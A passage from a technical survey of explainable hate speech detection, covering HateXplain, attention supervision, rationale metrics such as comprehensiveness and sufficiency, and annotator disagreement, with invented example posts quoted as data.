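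Implicitly hateful tweets are hard even to detect. The best classifier trained on the new data had an F1 of 70.4, and Perspective, without that training, had 55.2. For each of 6,346 such tweets, two annotators each named the target and wrote out the implied statement, which gave two references per tweet. Averaged over both references, GPT-2's scores were 58.9 BLEU and 48.3 ROUGE-L. Counting only the better match raised them to 75.3 and 65.9.

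ElSherief and colleagues suspect that overlap scores are too low. For a tweet that taunts Mexican immigrants, the model wrote "mexican people do not build things", while the annotator had written "mexicans are incompetent". They count this as a match in meaning, although the two statements share no exact word. But "women are less emotional" shows that the scores can also be too high, so there is no simple way to correct them.

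Later systems were evaluated with the same metrics. *Tox-BART* (2024) gave BART, a language model from the same generation as GPT-2, toxicity attributes to help it write the implied stereotype. This raised BLEU by 9.3 points and ROUGE-L by 17.1 over plain BART. Gains that large probably reflect some real improvement, but the scores can't distinguish better explanations from wording closer to the annotators'.

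### Who is speaking, and to whom

Sometimes even a person can't tell from the words alone whether a statement is offensive. "Your English is very good" can be an insult when a white man says it to a colleague who isn't white, but a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore added the situation, the speaker and the listener to each statement. It also expanded the explanation to seven free-text fields: the speaker's intent, the target group, the difference in power, the implied meaning, the listener's emotional reaction, the longer-term effect on how the listener thinks or acts, and the type of offense.

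People wrote very little of this. The statements came from an existing machine-generated dataset, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the contexts and filled in 32,582 frames for about one cent each. Human annotators then checked a sample of 567 frames. At least two of the three annotators judged 97% of the explanations likely, and all three did so for 84%. This made explanations far cheaper to collect, but the annotators judged them instead of writing them, and people may accept an explanation that they would not have come up with themselves.

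Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models on these frames and varied whether the models saw the context. Their results include a direct test of word overlap against human judgment:

| Context in training | Context in use | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Explanations all three raters found likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 33.0 | 47.6 | 66.5% |
| yes | no | 31.0 | 45.0 | 70.8% |
| yes | yes | 35.7 | 49.5 | 75.5% |

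The model that had context throughout came first by every measure. The two overlap metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L, ranked the other two models in the opposite order from people, so a researcher choosing between those two by the metrics alone would have picked the one whose explanations people liked less.

A second experiment paired each of 172 ambiguous statements with one context that made it offensive and one that made it harmless. A model that ignores context would give the same answer both times and get half right. GPT-3.5 reached 55.2%, because it labeled nearly everything offensive. The largest of the trained models reached 71.4%, although it was trained on GPT-3.5's output. GPT-3.5 also fell back on familiar stereotypes, as the much smaller GPT-2 had, even when a remark was harmless. It explained one such remark as implying that people of color are not usually articulate, when neither the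 remark nor its context mentioned people of color.

### Implied meaning in recent tests

Studies of implicit misogyny have found the same pattern in newer models. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024) reports that language models failed to produce the implied assumption 68% of the time in Italian and 50% of the time in English, and that a correct label did not guarantee a correct explanation. In *The “r” in “woman” stands for rights*, Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to pick the social dynamics behind a misogynistic text from a list and to mark the words responsible. The models relied mostly on associations between words.

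In *RAGing Against Misogyny*, Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) returned to the older corpora. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, 2,344 posts about women, all misogynistic, from Sap and colleagues and ElSherief and colleagues. The model recognized 96.6% of them as misogynistic, but a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

Two of the researchers also rated explanations for 100 of the posts. An explanation got 2 points if it identified the implied assumption with clear support, 1 if it was vague or incomplete, and 0 if it was unsupported. The average was 1.35, compared with 0.59 for Italian Facebook comments, which often require knowing the news story they respond to. Crescenzi and colleagues call this rating faithfulness, but it measures whether the text supports the explanation, not whether the explanation reflects the model's computation. This is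 closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

Giving the model passages from two books on misogyny and anti-feminism helped with some of the harder cases. One Italian comment read, ironically, "The female superiority". Without the passages, the model explained it as a claim that women have greater awareness and autonomy than their parents. With them, it identified the writer's suspicion of the idea. The passages raised the average rating for the Italian comments to 0.93. For the English posts, the average stayed almost unchanged at 1.36, though raters preferred the new explanations somewhat more often. However, the share of English posts that the model identified as misogynistic fell from 96.6% to 72.3%, so a developer who chose the system with the preferred explanations would have missed more than a quarter of the posts.

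*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from more languages, though it asks for a moral category instead of a written statement. It labels 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese as hate speech or not, and marks which moral concerns each tweet expresses, such as harm, cheating or betrayal, and which words express them. It tests Llama 3.3 70B and a GPT-4o model with three kinds of prompt. F1 for hate speech ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. F1 for the moral categories was below 0.35 in 19 of the 24 combinations of model, language and prompt, and all five exceptions were in Italian. Asking the GPT-4o model to reason step by step raised its F1 for moral categories from 0.38 to 0.44 in Italian but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 in English.

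Part of this gap comes from the number of classes, as it did in the competition on sexism, because picking one of ten moral categories is harder than answering yes or no. Trager and colleagues did score the categories leniently, accepting any of up to three that the annotator had chosen. But only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators, so models in the other languages were scored against one person's judgment.

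These tests all used models from 2024 or earlier, several of them small. They show that a model can give a good label with a poor explanation, but not how often the strongest models of 2026 do this.

Better models will also make overlap scores harder to interpret. *HateMirage* (Kasu, Biradar and colleagues, 2026) collected hateful YouTube comments that spread debunked claims. GPT-4 wrote each comment's target, intent and "implication", meaning its likely effect on society. People wrote their own versions for 500 comments, and GPT-4's ROUGE-L overlap with these was 0.63 for targets, 0.35 for intent and 0.20 for implications. Yet when two annotators rated GPT-4's explanations from 1 to 5 on another sample, the implications averaged between 3 and 4, not far below the targets. ROUGE-L must fall so steeply partly because a social effect can be phrased in many ways, while a target is usually one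 or two words.

The benchmark then uses GPT-4's explanations as references for smaller models. Kasu and colleagues warn that one of these, Microsoft's Phi-3, may have done well partly because its style resembles GPT-4's.

A fixed reference is also a problem because a post can imply several things at once. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) had three annotators per language read Reddit comments within their threads, identify each comment's main toxic implication, and answer structured questions about it. The researchers then reviewed every disagreement on 47 English comments. All three annotators had given the same answer for 34% to 82% of these comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected slips and counted different answers as agreement when they accepted them as equally right, the share was at least 72% for every question.

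One comment linked the 2023 earthquake in Turkey to President Erdogan's turn away from secularism. The software generated three summaries from the annotators' answers: that Muslim Turks had come to harm, that Erdogan had behaved badly, and that his government had behaved badly. The annotators accepted all three. A metric that compares a model's output with only one of them could give a low score to a correct answer, which is one reason to look for metrics that need no reference text.

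## HateXplain: marking the words behind a label

Researchers can test an explanation made of words from the post without a reference text, by deleting those words, running the model again and seeing what changes. HateXplain, which Mathew and colleagues presented at the 2021 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, brought this kind of explanation to hate speech detection. They had people highlight the words behind their labels, trained classifiers on the highlights, and scored the classifiers' own rationales.

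### The posts and the highlights

Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, using lists of terms common in hate speech. Three crowd workers labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and picked the groups it targeted from a list covering race, religion, gender and sexual orientation. The majority label was hateful for 5,935 posts, offensive for 5,480 and normal for 7,814. The workers split three ways on the other 919, which Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis.

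When most workers called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted the words that could justify the label. On average, they highlighted about 5.5 of a post's 23 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody highlighted anything in the normal posts, so the dataset has no human explanation of why a post containing a swear word or the name of a group is harmless, an explanation that a moderator may need after a false alarm.

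The search terms favor explicit language. The three content words that annotators highlighted most in hateful posts occur in 30% of those posts, and the top three for offensive posts occur in 47%. The remark about lowering standards to hire more women might never have entered this dataset. Also, 88% of the hateful posts come from Gab and 74% of the normal ones from Twitter, so a classifier could gain accuracy just by learning how people write on Gab. A faithful rationale ought to reveal whether it did.

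### From highlights to a training signal

Mathew and colleagues wanted classifiers to learn from the highlights as well as the labels. They used attention, a part of many neural networks that gives each token a weight. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token's internal representation counts when the network combines them. Because each token has one weight, attention is easy to compare with a set of highlights.

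Take an invented post, "All immigrants are vermin, honestly", and three annotators who agree that it is hateful but highlight different words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write each annotator's highlights as a row of ones and zeros, and average the rows to get a value m[i] for each token.
2. Turn these averages into target weights that add up to 1, using a softmax function with a temperature τ (tau): a[i] = exp(m[i]/τ) / Σ exp(m[j]/τ).
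3. During training, compare the network's attention weights â[i] with the targets: attention loss = −Σ a[i] log â[i].
4. Add the result to the usual penalty for wrong labels: total loss = label loss + λ × attention loss.

| | All | immigrants | are | vermin | honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
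| Average | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Target, τ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Target, τ = 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The softmax uses a temperature because at τ = 1 it does little to separate marked words from unmarked ones. A token that everyone marked gets only 2.7 times the weight of a token that nobody marked. In a 23-token post where everyone marked the same five tokens, the 18 unmarked tokens would together receive 57% of the target weight. A lower temperature concentrates the weight on the marked tokens, and Mathew and colleagues tuned it on their validation data. For a normal post, which has no marked tokens, they gave every token the same target weight.

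The factor λ (lambda) sets how much the highlights count relative to the labels. Mathew and colleagues tried six values from 0.001 to 100 and got the best labels at 100, the largest, so an even larger value might have worked better.

Mathew and colleagues trained two kinds of network this way. The simpler is a BiRNN, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, with one attention layer shortly before the output. The other is BERT, a Google language model from 2018, which has twelve layers with twelve sets of attention weights ("heads") in each. BERT adds a special token at the start of the text, and the classifier predicts the label from that token's final representation. They applied the attention loss to the weights that this token gives to the others in the last layer, and tried it on one, six and all twelve heads.

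### Getting a rationale out of a trained model

Attention also offers a simple way to extract a rationale, which is to take the tokens with the highest weights. Mathew and colleagues took the top five because human highlights are about that long.

Their second source was LIME, an attribution method that treats the model as a black box. LIME makes many copies of the post with random words removed, records the model's confidence for each copy, and fits a linear formula that predicts the confidence from which words are present. Each word's coefficient in the formula is its score.

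Suppose a model gives our invented post a confidence of 0.90 for "hateful". Without "vermin" the confidence falls to 0.20, without "honestly" it stays at 0.90, and without both it is 0.20. The formula that fits these four results gives "vermin" a score of 0.70 and "honestly" a score of 0. For a real post, LIME samples far more combinations. According to *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024), such methods need thousands of model runs per text, while attention weights are already computed as part of the prediction.

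### Four scores for a rationale

Mathew and colleagues scored the results with measures from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations. *ERASER* brings together seven datasets with human highlights, none about hate speech, and proposes measures of both plausibility and faithfulness.

Two of the plausibility measures compare the model's rationale with the human one. The first starts from intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens that two highlighted spans share divided by the number that either contains:

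IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A predicted span counts as a match if its IoU with a human span is above 0.5, and IoU-F1 is the F1 score computed from these matches. Token-F1 is computed from individual tokens instead. Its precision is the share of tokens marked by the model that people also marked, and its recall is the share of tokens marked by people that the model also marked.

If a person and a model each mark five adjacent words and three of them coincide, IoU is 3/7, or 0.43, which counts as a complete miss, while token-F1 is 0.6. If four coincide, IoU is 4/6, which counts as a full match, while token-F1 rises only to 0.8. The threshold for a match is a major reason for the low IoU-F1 scores on HateXplain. It is also demanding, because the average IoU between two annotators was only 0.54. Mathew and colleagues compare this with 0.36 for random sets of five tokens. That baseline seems high,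 because two such sets in a post of 23 tokens would have an average IoU of about 0.13.

The faithfulness measures use only the model. Let m(x) be its confidence in the label it chose for the text x, and let r be the rationale. Then

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the model's confidence in its label is 0.90 for the whole post, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.88 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the label depended heavily on the marked words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, so the marked words alone gave almost the same confidence as the whole post. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

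### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, two members of the ERASER team, had already argued against treating attention as an explanation, even though it is part of the model's computation. DeYoung and colleagues cite several other papers that support this view, including one showing that developers can train a model to have misleading attention weights.

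They suggest that the trouble arises because the weights apply to positions in the network's last layer, but readers take them to apply to words. By the time a network like BERT reaches that layer, the representation at each position has absorbed information from the rest of the text. A high weight on "honestly" may therefore mean that the network is using information about "vermin" that has moved there.

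DeYoung and colleagues' own results support the criticism. They ranked tokens by attention, by LIME and at random, and averaged comprehensiveness over several cut-offs. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037, hardly better than random (0.034) and far below LIME (0.212). On movie reviews, attention scored 0.129, clearly above random (0.058) but below LIME (0.187). Yet attention agreed better than LIME with the human highlights on the movie reviews, so it was more plausible there despite being less faithful.

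*Disagreeing Rationales* still uses attention in 2026 as a practical and common proxy for model explanations. A low score on one dataset doesn't prove that attention is uninformative in every network. But anyone who presents attention weights to a moderator as the reason for a label needs evidence that they reflect how that particular model chose it.

### What training on rationales changed

The first table gives Mathew and colleagues' results for labels. CNN-GRU is another older type of network, which they could not train on highlights because it has no attention layer. The last three columns are AUROC scores for bias, with hateful and offensive posts counted together as toxic. "Within group" measures how well a model separates toxic from normal posts that mention the same group. "Normal mentions" compares normal posts that mention a group with toxic posts that don't, and is low if the model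 treats the mention as a sign of toxicity. "Toxic mentions" compares toxic posts that mention a group with normal posts that don't. Each score combines the results for ten groups, giving extra weight to the worst.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Within group | Normal mentions | Toxic mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.654 | 0.623 | 0.659 |
| BiRNN without attention | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.604 | 0.671 |
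| BiRNN with attention | 0.621 | 0.614 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 |
| BiRNN with attention, plus rationales | 0.629 | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.674 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT plus rationales | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

Training on rationales raised BERT's accuracy from 0.690 to 0.698. On a test set of about 1,920 posts, that is about 15 more correct labels, which could be due to chance. The bias scores are more encouraging, especially the rise from 0.762 to 0.807 within groups. Mathew and colleagues write that every bias score improved, but in their table the BiRNN's score for normal mentions fell from 0.662 to 0.636, so it became more likely to confuse harmless posts about a group with toxic posts.

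The second table gives the explanation scores. The last column of numbers is better when it is lower.

| Model | Source of rationale | IoU-F1 | Token-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU | LIME | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| BiRNN without attention | LIME | 0.162 | 0.361 | 0.421 | −0.051 |
| BiRNN with attention | attention | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
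| BiRNN with attention | LIME | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| BiRNN with attention, plus rationales | attention | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BiRNN with attention, plus rationales | LIME | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT plus rationales | attention | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
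| BERT plus rationales | LIME | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The BiRNN became more plausible, with the token-F1 of its attention rising from 0.369 to 0.506, the best in the table. However, the training had adjusted the same attention weights that served as the explanation. With LIME, which uses only the model's outputs, token-F1 rose much less, from 0.386 to 0.407. The comprehensiveness of attention hardly changed. The network seems to have learned to attend to the words people had highlighted without depending on them much more than before.

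Researchers disagree about whether developers should train for plausibility at all. Jacovi and Goldberg later objected, as Resck and colleagues report, that an explanation method built to persuade may give reasons that played no part in the model's decisions. Resck and colleagues reply that training for plausibility is acceptable if it changes how the model decides and leaves the explanation method unchanged. By that standard, the BiRNN's LIME scores, but not its attention scores, are fair evidence of improvement.

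BERT's attention matched the human highlights less well after training on them, with token-F1 falling from 0.497 to 0.411. Sufficiency also worsened, from 0.057 to 0.160. Mathew and colleagues don't explain the drop, though they point out that they chose the training settings that gave the best labels and that others could choose settings that give the best explanations. They also report that plausibility and sufficiency improve as λ increases. This seems to conflict with their table, where ordinary BERT, which in effect has a λ of 0, scores better on both than BERT with a λ of 100.

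The small gain in label quality has not proved dependable either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) applied the same kind of attention loss to four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets. Average F1 improved on only six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model. Of these versions, BERT benefited least from HateXplain with only the words that all annotators had marked, while Pythia and ModernBERT benefited most from HateXplain with the words that any annotator had marked.

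### Running a model on broken sentences

The faithfulness scores need as much scrutiny as the explanations, because both deletion tests run the model on text that nobody would write. If the rationale for our invented post is "immigrants" and "vermin", the comprehensiveness test removes those words and leaves "All are honestly", while the sufficiency test keeps only "immigrants vermin". A classifier trained on whole posts hasn't learned how to score either fragment.

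The usual worry is that confidence may fall because the text has become strange, not because it has lost evidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) put the objection differently in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that removing the words certainly changed the output of one particular trained model, but that the output on unfamiliar text depends on accidents such as the random numbers training started from. People who read an explanation expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

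As an extreme case, suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank placeholder. Each importance score compares the model's score for the word with its score for the placeholder. Because the placeholder never appeared in training, its score is arbitrary, which makes every importance score partly arbitrary too.

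Faithfulness scores also depend on how the words are deleted. Hase and colleagues removed the same words from movie-review sentences by several methods and measured BERT's accuracy after each. BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate when the words were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with a placeholder. A researcher can therefore change a faithfulness score without changing the explanation.

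To get the models used to incomplete text, they added a copy of each training text with the same label and 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but the resulting models handled missing words much better. Many explanation scores got worse, however. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Part of the original score had probably come from the model's erratic behavior on incomplete text.

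The repair has limits for toxicity detection. None of the six datasets is about hate speech, where the evidence is often only a few words. Random deletion would turn many hateful posts into harmless fragments still labeled "hateful", and a model could learn to flag harmless text. The repair also requires retraining, so the tests would evaluate the retrained model rather than the classifier a platform already uses.

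Unfamiliar fragments also give developers a way to cheat. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly inflated both comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. In principle, a model could get excellent scores by returning low confidence when words are missing and high confidence when given a short list of keywords, while treating real posts exactly as before. Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, an alternative that scores explanations with a separate model trained on incomplete texts, by encoding the label in the choice of words for the explanation.

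A milder form of the problem arises without any intent to cheat. Resck and colleagues trained classifiers partly on texts cut down to the words people had highlighted. For one small model on HateXplain, sufficiency improved by 0.25 while comprehensiveness became slightly worse. The improvement may come partly from the model having seen such shortened texts in training, as well as from better explanations.

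### Negative scores and the top five words

Four of the ten sufficiency scores in the table are negative, all for LIME. In these cases the model was, on average, more confident when given five words than when given the whole post. Lower scores count as better, so Mathew and colleagues name CNN-GRU, at −0.082, the best model on this measure.

It isn't clear that −0.082 is better than 0. Kamp and colleagues point out that at 0 the rationale alone gives the same confidence as the full text. Below 0, the remaining words were lowering the model's confidence in its label. Suppose a post quotes an insult to condemn it, and the model is 70% confident that the post is offensive but might be 95% confident given only the insult. The sufficiency of −0.25 looks excellent, but the rationale has left out the condemnation, which affected the model's confidence.

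Kamp and colleagues therefore suggest calling sufficiency "contextual impact". They expected predictions to be correct more often when human highlights had low (good) sufficiency scores, since those highlights would contain strong evidence. When they compared the tenth of texts with the highest scores to the tenth with the lowest, they mostly found the opposite. They conclude that sufficiency measures how the rest of the text interacts with the rationale, and is a poor guide to how informative the rationale is.

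The choice of five tokens also distorts the scores. If people marked only two words in a post, a model that selects both must still select three others, so its token-F1 cannot exceed 0.57. In a post of ten tokens, five are half the text, so a test that keeps only those five is easy to pass.

DeYoung and colleagues also used the average length of human highlights as a cut-off, but offered an alternative that averages scores over cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. It suits the long documents in their benchmark better than social media posts, since 1% of a 23-token post is less than a quarter of a token. A newer variant avoids cut-offs by altering each token by an amount that depends on its weight. When *Disagreeing Rationales* applied it to BERT trained on rationales, comprehensiveness was 0.421, almost the same as with a five-token cut-off, but sufficiency rose from 0.160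 to 0.411.

Mathew and colleagues' table also lacks a row for random rationales, which DeYoung and colleagues had included in theirs. Deleting any five words from a short post may lower a model's confidence somewhat, so without that baseline we can't tell how much of a comprehensiveness score of 0.447 comes from choosing the right five.

A related baseline is the model's output on an empty text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that short or empty rationales for harmless comments seemed highly sufficient, because a classifier that predicts "no attack" by default will do so whatever words remain. The paper therefore rescales both scores by the difference between the model's output with the full text and with none. In the example above, if the model's confidence in "hateful" were 0.10 for an empty text, removing all the words would lower it by 0.80. Removing only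 the rationale lowers it by 0.55, or 69% of that.

### Comparing one model with another

Much of the discussion of HateXplain compares models with each other. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed why deletion scores do not support such comparisons, using two tiny models. Each adds up four inputs, all equal to 1, with fixed weights:

- model 1: 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4
- model 2: 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2

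The weights are the true importance of each input, so an explanation that lists them is perfectly faithful for both models. Removing the inputs one at a time, most important first, lowers model 1's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. Model 2's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. Model 2 scores better only because it relies mainly on one input.

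Edin and colleagues found the same effect in real language models. On short restaurant and business reviews, the best score that any ranking of words could reach averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score between the worst and best that are possible for that model and text:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

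Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order in which the words can be deleted, and ten words can be deleted in more than 3.6 million orders. An approximate search took about a minute for a text of a hundred tokens on a data-center processor. Rescaling often changed how models ranked against each other, but it mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within each model. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies whose comparisons between models are in doubt, including the one by Resck and colleagues.

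HateXplain's scores use a single cut-off instead of an average, but the argument still applies. Removing only the most important input lowers the output of model 1 by 0.4 and that of model 2 by 0.7. BERT before training on rationales and BERT after it are also two different models. The rise in sufficiency from 0.057 to 0.160 could mean that attention had become a less faithful explanation, or that the model had started using more than five words.

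Comparing attention with LIME within the same model is safer. In ordinary BERT, attention scored slightly better on comprehensiveness (0.447 against 0.436) and LIME scored better on sufficiency (0.008 against 0.057, where lower is better). After training on rationales, LIME was well ahead on both comprehensiveness (0.500 against 0.424) and sufficiency (0.004 against 0.160). Training BERT's attention on rationales seems to have made it a poorer guide to the model's decisions. But the tests may favor LIME, because both LIME and the tests judge words by how deleting them changes the prediction.

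### Which deletion test to believe

The two tests can also give conflicting results for a single model. Suppose a post calls immigrants "vermin" and "parasites", and a classifier labels it hateful rather than offensive, with a confidence of 0.90. The table shows two possible one-word rationales, with invented figures.

| Rationale | Confidence without it | Confidence with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
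|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigrants" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "vermin" | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Removing "immigrants" sharply lowers confidence in the label "hateful" because the post no longer attacks a group. Removing "vermin" lowers it less because "parasites" remains. "Immigrants" is therefore the better rationale by comprehensiveness, but "vermin" is better by sufficiency.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures and between either of them and a third. They argue that the conflict does not come from measurement error. Highlighting a word can mean either that the label depended on it or that the word was enough to produce the label, and one can be true when the other is false. More precise measurement would not settle which meaning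 was intended.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose a test based on what the explanation is for, and should justify their choice. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected loan applicants. In content moderation, a user who wants to know which words to change needs to know what the label depended on, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant test. Sufficiency is more useful for a moderator who sees only the highlighted words and has to decide whether they justify removing the post.

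## When annotators highlight different words

Researchers who score a model's rationale against human highlights have to decide which humans to compare it with. Mathew and colleagues averaged their annotators' highlights for training, while later teams usually took a majority vote on each word. *Disagreeing Rationales* compares several of these choices. The team trained BERT models on highlights combined in different ways and scored all the models with the same measures.

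One study used HateXplain for English and HateBRXplain for Portuguese. HateBRXplain has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labeled the comments as offensive or not and highlighted words to justify their labels. They agreed on the highlights more than HateXplain's crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 against 0.49. The average overlap (IoU) between two annotators' highlights was 0.67 in Portuguese and 0.35 in English. Mathew and colleagues had reported 0.54 for English, so the two teams probably calculated it differently.

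### Combining three sets of highlights

Take an invented complaint, "Cyclists are selfish clowns who ruin everything". Three annotators call it offensive but mark different words.

| | Cyclists | are | selfish | clowns | who | ruin | everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
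| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Union | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A hard rationale keeps the words that most annotators marked, and a union rationale keeps every word that anyone marked. A soft rationale scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it.

A model that reproduces the hard rationale perfectly has an IoU of 1 with annotator 1 and 0.67 with annotator 2, but only 0.25 with annotator 3, which is a miss under the usual threshold of 0.5. A model that reproduces the union matches annotators 2 and 3, with an IoU of 0.6 each, but misses annotator 1, with an IoU of 0.4.

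Some HateXplain posts have only two sets of highlights, so the definition of "majority" affects which words a method keeps. One of the methods below keeps a word if more than half of the annotators marked it, and the other keeps it if at least half did. With two annotators, the first method keeps only the words that both marked, while the second keeps every word that either marked.

### Predicting hidden highlights

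Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022), in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, noticed that Mathew and colleagues' method can give the network the same kind of attention target for hateful and normal posts. If annotators mark every word of a hateful post, all its words get the same weight, as in a normal post.

Their alternative, masked rationale prediction, trains BERT in two stages. In the first, the model reads a post together with the majority highlights for some of its words, and predicts the highlights for the rest. For the complaint above, the input might show that annotators marked "Cyclists" but not "are", and the model would have to predict whether they marked "clowns". In a normal post, the right answer is always "not marked". The second stage trains the resulting network on labels alone, without highlights in the input, so the classifier can handle posts that nobody has annotated.

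This method reached an accuracy of 0.704 on HateXplain, against 0.698 for Mathew and colleagues' BERT with rationales. The token-F1 of its attention was 0.504, well above the 0.411 of their model, but ordinary BERT already scored 0.497. The clearest gain was in separating toxic posts that mention a group from normal posts that don't, where AUROC rose from 0.763 to 0.854.

Some of that gain came from the extra training stage. When Kim and colleagues had BERT predict hidden words in the first stage instead of hidden highlights, the same AUROC was 0.809 and accuracy was 0.700. Another version, which had to predict all the highlights from the text alone, reached an accuracy of 0.707, slightly better than the main method's. Revealing some of the highlights, the method's new idea, made little difference to the labels.

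### Steering one attention head

Supervised rational attention is more direct. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, picked one of BERT's 144 attention heads and penalized differences between its weights and the majority highlights:

alignment loss = (1/n) × Σ (a[i] − r[i])²

total loss = label loss + α × alignment loss

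Here n is the number of tokens, a[i] is the attention weight of token i, and r[i] is 1 if the majority marked it and 0 otherwise. They set α to 10 and applied the alignment loss only to offensive and hateful posts. For the complaint about cyclists, the loss is smallest when "Cyclists" and "clowns" each get a weight of 0.5. It can't reach zero, because the weights add up to 1 and the values of r add up to 2.

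The resulting highlights were much closer to the human ones. IoU-F1 was 0.539, compared with 0.120 for the original HateXplain model, and token-F1 was 0.651 instead of 0.411. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.696 against 0.698. Of the tokens the model highlighted, 94% were in the human rationale, but it highlighted only 58% of the tokens that people had marked.

It is less clear that the highlighted words matter more to the model's decision. Removing them lowered confidence by about as much as it did in the original model (comprehensiveness was 0.417, compared with 0.424). Eilertsen and colleagues also tried each of the twelve heads in the same layer, and IoU-F1 stayed between 0.528 and 0.551, which they see as a sign of robustness. But we would also expect this if almost any head can learn to highlight the right words while the rest of the network produces labels much as before. Raising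 α from 0 to 100 increased IoU-F1 from 0.019 to 0.572, while macro-F1 for the labels only rose from 0.671 to 0.694, with no steady trend in between.

The model was worse than the original at separating toxic from normal posts that mention the same group, with an AUROC of 0.714 against 0.807. Eilertsen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between explainability and fairness, but the AUROC was already 0.717 when α was 0 and the highlights had no effect, which suggests otherwise. The gap may come from another difference in the setup, since they made their own split of the data but took the older models' scores from earlier papers.

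### Rankings that depend on the measure

*Disagreeing Rationales* retrained both methods on the different kinds of highlights. The table shows results for English. Where the team tried two loss formulas with soft rationales, the table gives the results for the formula that produced better highlights.

| Method | Highlights | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Token-F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original HateXplain model | soft | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 |
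| Masked rationale prediction | hard | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Masked rationale prediction | union | 0.703 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| Masked rationale prediction | soft | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| Supervised rational attention | hard | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| Supervised rational attention | union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
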